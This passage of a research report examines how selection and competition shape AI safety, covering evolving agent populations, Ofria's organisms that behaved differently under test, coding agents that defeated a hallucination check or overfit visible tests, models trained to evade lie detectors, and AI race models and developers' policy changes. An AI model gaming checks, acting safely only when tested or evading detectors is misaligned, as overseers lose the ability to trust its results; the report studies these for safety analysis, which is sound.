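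If the drift was real, the effect of each market is better measured against the neutral population than against the starting one. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines, but the final population was only 27 points more accurate than the neutral one. This comparison probably understates the effect of the fines, because the program replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round in that market instead of two, so prompts went through fewer rewrites. In the market with a token charge, accuracy fell by 27 points, which left the final population 57 points less accurate than the neutral one. Turnover there was almost the same as in the neutral condition, and selection seems to have overcome a tendency towards more careful prompts.

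### Accuracy as a stand-in for safety

Accuracy at multiplication stands in for any useful quality that people fail to pay for. The experiment did not test safety constraints, such as whether agents lied, refused harmful requests or asked before deleting files. Whether safety would decline in the same way as accuracy depends on how it is linked to token use, which may vary between constraints. Checking a plan against a list of rules takes extra text, but a flat refusal usually takes less text than doing the job, so a charge for tokens might even favour refusal.

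The token market was also unusually lax, since it paid full price for wrong answers. Suppose a market both charged for tokens and fined errors. Careful agents like those at the end of the first market would use 283 more tokens per answer than careless ones, but would be wrong 6% of the time instead of 90%. They would do better than the careless agents if the fine were above about 337 units, or about 1,685 if customers noticed only one error in five. Pilgrim and colleagues propose mixed markets as a follow-up. They used only one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot, so their experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how common it is.

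Security may be a more realistic example, although the evidence comes from adaptation rather than selection. Shao and colleagues tested agents that write software tools and save them for later tasks. In more than 76% of cases, the agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities. If an agent saves any tool that completes the task, it will save insecure tools as readily as secure ones.

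### Organisms that passed by standing still

People who want to select for safety have to select for a score on a safety test. The score and safety are separate, correlated traits, so selecting for the score makes agents safer only to the extent that agents with better scores really are safer.

Researchers who evolve programs have often seen them score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about evolution producing something the experimenter didn't expect. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and got high scores by falling over. The stories can't show how often this happens, because Lehman, Clune and colleagues had asked for surprising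 ones.

The closest example to a safety test is an anecdote about Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. The organisms were small self-copying programs that could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements so he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

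Copying speed stayed constant at first, but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. But in the main population, they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

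These organisms could not plan or intend to deceive anyone. Mutation produced some that were always slow, some that were always fast, and some that were fast only outside the test. The test removed the ones that were always fast. That left the slow ones to compete with organisms that passed the test but were as fast outside it as the ones removed.

The same can happen with AI agents if unsafe behaviour brings in more money. Agents that are unsafe only when nobody is testing them have no advantage over agents that are always unsafe until a test removes the always-unsafe ones. The agents that behave safely only during the test don't need to understand it, as long as they respond to some difference between it and ordinary work.

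### Coding agents that score well

In modern coding agents, unlike Ofria's organisms, a language model proposes the changes, so a single rewrite can do what once took many random mutations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the system that Boudry and the biologists disagreed about. After the agents had rewritten their own code 80 times, the best one solved 50% of a set of software problems, up from 20%. It also improved on problems that had played no part in selection, which suggests most of the gain was real skill.

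In a smaller experiment with the same system, the language model behind the agents sometimes claimed to have used a software tool when it had not, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided this, and ran the system for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by defeating the check and left the problem unsolved.

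A language model, not selection, produced that change, but selection by score would have spread it because the system favours high-scoring parents. A developer who looked only at the scores would have copied the wrong agent. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents. They report that such cases were more frequent when the code was not hidden.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes programs that get high scores without making useful progress as a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs. A separate AI agent reviewed each experiment beforehand and caught many common loopholes, but others still emerged during the runs.

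Penalties have the same weakness here as in population-based training. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a penalised constraint if that gives a higher total score. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, telling the system that any solution breaking the constraint is invalid, whatever its score. It also advises users to check the winning solutions on data not used in the experiment.

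Such checks can reveal large differences. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests and hidden tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden ones checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the task, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. More attempts did not reliably close the gap.

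Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but some of it may just be poor engineering, since an agent can build each feature separately and fail to connect them without exploiting the tests. The cause makes little difference to selection. If developers choose which agents to copy by their results on the visible tests, an agent whose features work together has no advantage over one whose features don't.

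### When better tests solve the problem

Hidden tests can make selection favour honest effort. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code over eight days. Each new version worked on tasks with scores it could see, but the program kept it only if it did better on data it could not see. The program accepted seven of the 99.

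The researchers then tested some of these versions on a different kind of task and counted how often an agent raised the visible score without a matching real improvement. The original did so in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final version in 12 (32%). An agent that people had developed over two years did so in 39%. The researchers had not selected for this reduction, but exploiting a visible score gains an agent nothing on hidden data, so selection for the hidden score probably also favoured agents that did it less. The result comes from one run and only 38 test cases, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused it.

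Hiding a test is not enough if some unsafe agents can still pass it. Suppose a population contains 100 liars, and lying gives an agent 20% more copies per generation than honesty does. Ninety of the liars are clumsy, and a test catches 90% of them each generation. The other ten are subtle, and the test catches only 10% of them. At first, the test catches 82% of all liars. If the number of honest agents stays the same, only about 13 liars remain after three generations, and the test appears to work. But nearly all of the remaining liars are subtle, and their number grows by 8% per generation. After 30 generations there are about 100 liars again, and the test now catches only 10% of them.

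The long-run result therefore depends on the share of *subtle* liars that the test catches. In this example, their numbers fall only if it catches more than one in six of them. A second test that catches different lies could reach that rate, even if it catches fewer lies overall than the first.

Training against a test raises the same problem within a single model. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using a detector that looked for signs of lying in their internal activity. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3*t* on average, so honesty should score higher whenever *t* is above one third.

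Their detectors caught between about 35% and nearly all lies, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. Yet some models learned to evade the detector while lying in more than 85% of their answers. A model that tries many answers during training can find lies the detector misses, which lowers *t*. Models became honest if the detector was accurate enough, or if training strongly discouraged large departures from the original model. Training on a fixed set of answers, which allows less exploration, kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic levels of detection.

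Varied tests help when an agent depends on a fixed cue, as Ofria's organisms did at first. They help less when unsafe behaviour is rare. An agent that misbehaves in half of its tasks has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it then does a million tasks, it will misbehave about 100 times. Repeated testing can make small, frequent harms much less common, but it does little to prevent a rare failure that would be disastrous the first time.

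A good test also becomes less useful if developers use it too often. Suppose a hidden test passes one unsafe agent in 20. If a developer replaces each agent that fails with a new one, and all the agents are unsafe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass within 20 attempts. A test used to decide which agents survive is part of selection, even if no agent ever sees it. To find out whether the survivors are safer, the developer needs another test whose results never affect which agents are copied.

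Ofria's final remedy tracked the organisms' descendants instead of relying on one trial of each mutant. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose could support the same remedy for AI agents if the records also covered what each version does at work. Developers could then withdraw a whole line of descendants when its conduct gets worse. They could also catch a purchasing agent that lies only to real suppliers, if somebody compares its claims with the facts. The records would not expose lies that nobody can check, and people would learn of a rare disaster only after it had happened.

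## Developers as the competing population: models of an AI race

This report has so far treated developers mainly as breeders who decide which agents to copy, but developers also compete with one another. A company that tests a model for three months may lose its market to one that tests for two weeks. Since at least 2013, researchers have modelled this competition as a race between companies or states to be the first to build a very powerful AI system.

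Companies differ from purchasing agents in ways that matter for the theory. There are few of them, so if one of three leading companies drops a safety test, the market immediately changes for the other two. Companies can also anticipate that a rival will weaken its safety measures and respond in advance, or sign an agreement to prevent it. And they imitate successful rivals instead of reproducing. Strictly speaking, imitation is deliberate choice, not selection, although some race models describe it with the mathematics of selection.

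A disaster would also mostly harm people outside the race, who have little say in how companies run it. Most of the models include only the racers' own gains and losses, which limits what we can learn from them about regulation.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that teams look ahead. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

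A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. A team gains one point by giving up all safety. That point rarely decides the race if µ is 10, but often does if µ is 1.

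Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level, *a*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *ae* to the team, because the project succeeds with probability *a* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε*ae*/µ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

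*a* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams in a two-team race choose full safety, while teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

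| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the risk, as expected, but so does information about the teams' capabilities. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough to discourage the runner-up from overtaking it. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. The runner-up could then overtake it only by giving up all safety, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster because the race is close.

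More teams can also make a race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When skill matters a lot (µ = 10) and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The result about information suggests that companies might take more risks if they publish how close they are to one another in capability. It doesn't show that publishing safety practices would be harmful, because the teams in this model cannot make agreements that such information would help to enforce.

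In a later model, dividing an industry among more firms is also dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

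In other models, the players are states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why both countries are speeding up investment when, under standard investment theory, extreme uncertainty is a reason to wait. Tan explains this as a game of pre-emption, in which a player that waits risks letting its rival move first.

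### When unsafe firms win against the common interest

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model firms that imitate others instead of looking ahead. Pairs of firms from a population of 100 race for a prize, and firms tend to adopt the practices of those that earn more. A safe firm pays for precautions every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm skips them and moves at a faster speed *s*. Firms that finish together share the prize. An unsafe firm that would otherwise keep its winnings has a probability *p* of causing a disaster through its shortcuts and losing everything.

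Firms also earn a little in every round, but if the prize is large enough, we can ignore this income and the cost of precautions. Payoffs are averages per round, so a firm that wins the same prize in less time has a higher payoff. If we count the whole prize, won at safe speed, as 1, the payoffs are:

| | Against a safe firm | Against an unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

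If every firm is safe, each earns 1/2. If every firm is unsafe, each earns (1 − *p*)*s*/2. Firms are therefore better off when all of them are safe if 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, which means:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

To see which practice selection favours, take a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe firm meets each type half the time and earns 1/4 on average. An unsafe firm earns (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/4. Safe firms earn more if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), which means:

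*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

In a large population, a single safe firm is more likely to convert an unsafe industry than a single unsafe firm is to convert a safe one exactly when this same condition holds.

When unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, the same figures that Han and colleagues give. Between these two levels of risk, unsafe conduct wins even though every firm would earn more if all were safe. At a risk of 60%, for example, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. An unsafe firm earns 0.6 against a safe one, two safe firms earn 0.5 each, two unsafe firms earn 0.3 each, and a safe firm earns nothing against an unsafe one.

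Above a risk of 67%, however, an unsafe firm in a safe industry earns less than the safe firms do. At 70%, for example, it earns 0.45, while the safe firms earn 0.5 from one another. An industry that starts out safe can therefore stay safe. But at that risk, safe firms have the advantage only while they make up at least 82% of the industry, so a few mistakes or newcomers could tip it towards unsafe conduct. Even at a risk of 90%, an industry with fewer than about 18% safe firms would become less safe, because most safe firms would lose their races and others would have no reason to imitate them.

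Reciprocity, which protects cooperation in many repeated games, hardly helps here. Han and colleagues added firms that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. By the time such a firm responds to an unsafe rival, it is a step behind, and it never catches up because both then move at the same speed.

More competitors make the problem worse. With five firms in each race, selection favours safety only when the risk exceeds 94%, because a single unsafe firm can take the prize from four safe ones. The lower threshold stays at 33%.

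In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the dilemma can reverse. Suppose two firms compete for 4 units of income per round, precautions cost 1, and customers discover unsafe work half the time and then refuse to pay for that round. Selection then favours safe firms over unsafe ones at any level of risk, even though, when the risk is below 33%, firms would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in such cases. But they measure social welfare by the firms' average payoff, so their conclusion ignores the harm a disaster would do to anyone else.

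### What happens if the assumptions change

Small changes to the payoffs can move both thresholds a long way. In the table, unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones unless stated otherwise.

| Change to the model | All firms earn more if all are safe when the risk exceeds | Selection favours safety when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 78% |
| Unsafe firms are only 1% faster | 1% | 67% |
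| The prize is worth the same whenever a firm wins it | 0% | 67% |
| The slower firm gets 40% of the prize | 33% | 33% |
| Half of unsafe winners cannot sell, and the prize is lost | 0% | 56% |
| Half of unsafe winners cannot sell, and a safe rival gets the prize | 0% | 11% |
| Firms imitate successful firms and overlook failed ones | 33% | Never |

*Safety slows development.* Making precautions quicker has a limited effect, because a firm that is only 1% faster without them still takes the whole prize. Selection therefore favours unsafe conduct up to a risk of 67%. If precautions took no time, the safe firm would tie instead of losing, and the dilemma would disappear. Some safety work might even speed up development, for example by making a model reliable enough to sell, and a firm that did only this kind of safety work would win its races.

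Sharing the prize works better than saving a little time. If the slower firm gets 40%, both thresholds are 33%, and selection no longer works against the firms' common interest. A market that supports several successful products is therefore less dangerous than a winner-take-all market.

The model by Han and colleagues assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe firm. They also tested a version in which safe rivals lose some or all of their earnings. The thresholds for a short race did not change, because a safe firm that has lost the race has almost nothing to lose. Spreading the harm among racers also gives an unsafe firm no new reason for caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster harms everyone, but teams with enough enmity toward each other still risk one.

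Harm to outsiders changes what is best for society without changing what firms do. Suppose a disaster destroys the prize and also does nine times as much damage to the public. Society as a whole is then better off with safe firms whenever the risk exceeds about 3%, but selection still favours unsafe firms up to a risk of 78%. At a risk of 10%, the firms would all earn more by being unsafe, but the expected harm to the public would outweigh their gains.

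*Buyers do not care whether the winner was safe.* In the original model, an unsafe firm that customers catch loses one round's income but can still win the prize, so detection has almost no effect in a short race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with vaccines. A vaccine developer has to show regulators that it followed safety procedures before collecting the prize, while the winner of an AI race can usually release its product without such a check. The table shows that a check is much more effective if the prize goes to a safe rival instead of being lost. If half of unsafe winners cannot sell, selection favours safety when the risk is above 11% if a safe rival gets the prize, compared with 56% if nobody does.

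*Firms copy whoever earns most.* The thresholds do not depend on how closely firms follow earnings. If firms follow them loosely, the same practice has the advantage, but both remain common. Which earnings firms see matters more. The model assumes that they count failures, but real managers may study the leading company and forget those that collapsed. If firms look only at survivors, unsafe conduct always appears to earn more, and selection favours it however high the risk is.

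Foresight could help between 67% and 78%, where safe firms would lose by switching to unsafe conduct but imitation still tends to favour it. Below 67%, even a firm with perfect foresight gains by being unsafe, so keeping it safe requires an enforceable agreement.

Some writers doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point goes beyond Han's basic model, in which the fast firms ignore their rivals. If a state's decision to race causes its opponent to start, the state should compare a race with no race, not only consider how to respond to an opponent that is already racing.

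### Sanctions, rewards and over-regulation

Firms can also try to change each other's behaviour. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a safe firm that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Doing so also slows the safe firm down.

Strong punishment works even when it also severely slows the punisher. Suppose a safe firm can halt both itself and its unsafe rival, so that neither wins the prize. Punishers still finish their races against other safe firms, while unsafe firms profit only from races against each other. Selection therefore favours punishers over unsafe firms throughout the dilemma zone, from a risk of 33% upwards.

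When punishment harms the punisher little and the rival severely, it also suppresses unsafe conduct below the 33% threshold, where firms would earn more without precautions. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarding firm speeds up other safe firms and slows itself down slightly. If a reward adds 1 to the partner's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, rewarding firms have the advantage over unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 67%. For ordinary safe firms, the threshold is 78%. However, safe firms that accept rewards without giving any do better still, so rewarding firms remain rare. In the dilemma zone, punishment was usually at least as effective as rewards, but rewards did not reduce unsafe conduct at low risk. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is.

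That recommendation depends on ignoring harm to the public. If a disaster would do outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, precautions are excessive only when the risk of disaster is below about 3%. A regulator who is unsure whether the risk is 1% or 50% then risks much more harm by punishing too little than by punishing too much.

### Agreements that firms can refuse

In the model of voluntary commitments, two firms can agree before the race to take safety precautions, and face punishment only if they break the agreement. A firm that refuses to commit can skip precautions without a penalty. But most firms willing to commit take precautions only if their rival commits too, so a firm that refuses gains no lead over them.

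A firm that refuses therefore always ends up in an unsafe race, while two firms that commit have a safe one. In most of the dilemma zone, the safe race gives a higher payoff, and firms that commit and punish cheats become the most common type. At low risk, the unsafe race gives a higher payoff, and firms that refuse take over. Whether firms commit thus depends on the risk, without a regulator having to estimate it.

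The result was similar when an outside institution punished cheats. If punishment was too weak relative to its cost, some firms signed agreements and then broke them. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as another form of punishment.

The threat that makes these agreements work could be dangerous with more companies. If four companies are willing to be safe only when all five commit, one refusal makes all five unsafe. Because the companies choose whatever benefits them most, they would also refuse at a risk of 10%, even though the public would want them to commit.

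### Large firms and their neighbours

The models described so far give every firm the same number of rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed firms on networks, where each firm races against its neighbours and sometimes copies them. On a square grid, where every firm has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks with a few highly connected firms and many with few connections, unsafe conduct became much less common in short races.

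A highly connected firm adds up its earnings from many races. If it and its neighbours are safe, its total is large, and the neighbours copy it. The effect nearly disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of connections. It therefore depends on firms using total earnings to decide whom to copy, so that they are more likely to copy a company with 50 modest successes than one with two big ones.

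The researchers then made some firms permanently safe, starting with the most connected. In short races, a small number of these firms moved many others towards safety. In long races, making only the most connected firm permanently safe, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This suggests regulators could achieve a lot by concentrating on a few central companies. But the simulated networks, with about a thousand firms, resemble the wider industry that builds on AI more than the handful of companies that train the most powerful models. Among that handful, a permanently safe leader might lose the race.

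### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them.

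Winners could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that risk-averse people would choose it less often than others. The data supported neither prediction.

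The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player's expected payoff is about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. Both are far above 59, so the first Unsafe choice is almost as tempting at 90% as at 60%.

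In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one company's shortcuts lead others to take them too, though the researchers caution that such associations do not establish cause.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much competition itself increased risk-taking. Measuring that would require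 some participants to develop the same technology alone.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With fairly strong selection, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% when it is 90%. People showed no such drop. The model came closest to their behaviour when payoffs had little influence on which strategies players imitated and strategies often changed at random. The model also leaves out the strategy of taking a single shortcut, which may be the most tempting one.

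### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

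GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like a typical person. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, the human sequences fell into all 11 groups, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two groups, both beginning with two Safe moves. A simulated industry in which one model plays every company would therefore miss much of the human variety that selection acts on.

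The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The larger models may understand the game much better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

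In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found that Unsafe choices did not increase steadily with the number of players, unlike in the models of Han and Armstrong. Falling behind had no consistent effect either. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

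## What competition has done to developers' safety practices so far

AI companies have been making decisions about speed and safety for years, and they have explained many of them in public. These decisions are harder to interpret than an experiment because every large developer has rivals, so a company that relaxes a rule always does so under competition, whatever its reasons. To attribute the change to competition, we need some evidence that the company would have kept the rule if it had had no rivals. Its own explanation helps, but a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise also has a good reason to blame its rivals.

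### Anthropic's promise to stop training

The strongest evidence that competition weakens safety practices comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that based safeguards on what a model could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

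Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this promise. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

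This reasoning closely matches the race models, but Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". No careless rival had overtaken it during a pause. The company changed its rule in advance, so the change was a deliberate choice and not a result of selection.

Competition was only one of the reasons for the change. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured growth over regulation.

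Its remaining reason, that some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for any company to achieve alone, would apply even to a company without rivals. RAND, a research organisation, says its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A monopolist that had promised to meet such a standard would also have to stop for a long time or change its promise. But it could stop without losing customers to a competitor, so competition probably made the promise much harder to keep.

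Anthropic followed the policy when it introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. Before the higher levels came into force, it dropped its promise to pause, so the promise was never tested when it would have been hard to keep. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Even before 2026, the promise was not unconditional, because a footnote in the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

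### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Other developers have similar clauses. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

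These clauses show that companies consider competition when they write their rules. They are weaker evidence of how companies act, because no developer appears to have announced using one. They could still be dangerous, since one careless release could trigger several at once.

Conditional rules can also work in the other direction. An appendix to Anthropic's February policy sets out when the company will match or wait for others. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

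| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
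| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case in which the race models predict the most danger. Both promises also require good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic says it will often lack. A developer that wanted its rivals to be bound by such promises would therefore have to show them its own safeguards.

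*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Since the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. Under the February wording, its duty to delay would then depend mostly on how well it thinks its rivals have contained the risk.

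### The dispute over military use

Customers can also put pressure on a developer's safety constraints. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks. Anthropic kept two limits, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

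In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on that use. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic, which had kept both limits, remained shut out of defence contracts.

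This case is closer to selection than the change to the scaling policy, because Anthropic kept its rule and a customer that disliked the rule went to another supplier. The people the rule protects, such as Americans who might come under surveillance, had no part in the choice. Competition made the department's threat to drop Claude much more convincing, because other suppliers could do the work.

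Two facts complicate this explanation. First, OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. If they are equally strict in practice, the department changed suppliers without removing the constraint, although the two contracts might leave different room for interpretation. Second, the government labeled its old supplier a risk. A customer that only wanted fewer restrictions would not need to do that, so political hostility probably explains part of what happened.

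Other customers seem to have reacted the opposite way. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free app chart soon after the president's order. Publicity alone may have caused some of those downloads, but the episode suggests that a developer that keeps a limit can lose one large buyer and attract many small ones.

### Companies that stopped anyway

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most advanced models.

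| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
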